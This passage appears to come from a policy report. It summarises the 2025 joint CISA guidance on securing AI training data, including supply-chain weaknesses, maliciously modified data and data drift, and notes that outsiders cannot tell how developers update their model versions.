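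CISA's *AI Data Security* gives more practical advice. The US cybersecurity agency issued it in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a change in the data over time. It recommends controls for four phases of a system's life. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance.

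Outsiders have few ways to check whether a developer compares the factual answers of different model versions. OpenAI and Google do not make clear in their AI Act training summaries whether they update their models through continual pre-training. If a new release answers a question differently from the last one, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether the cause was an update, a new pre-training run from scratch or different post-training.
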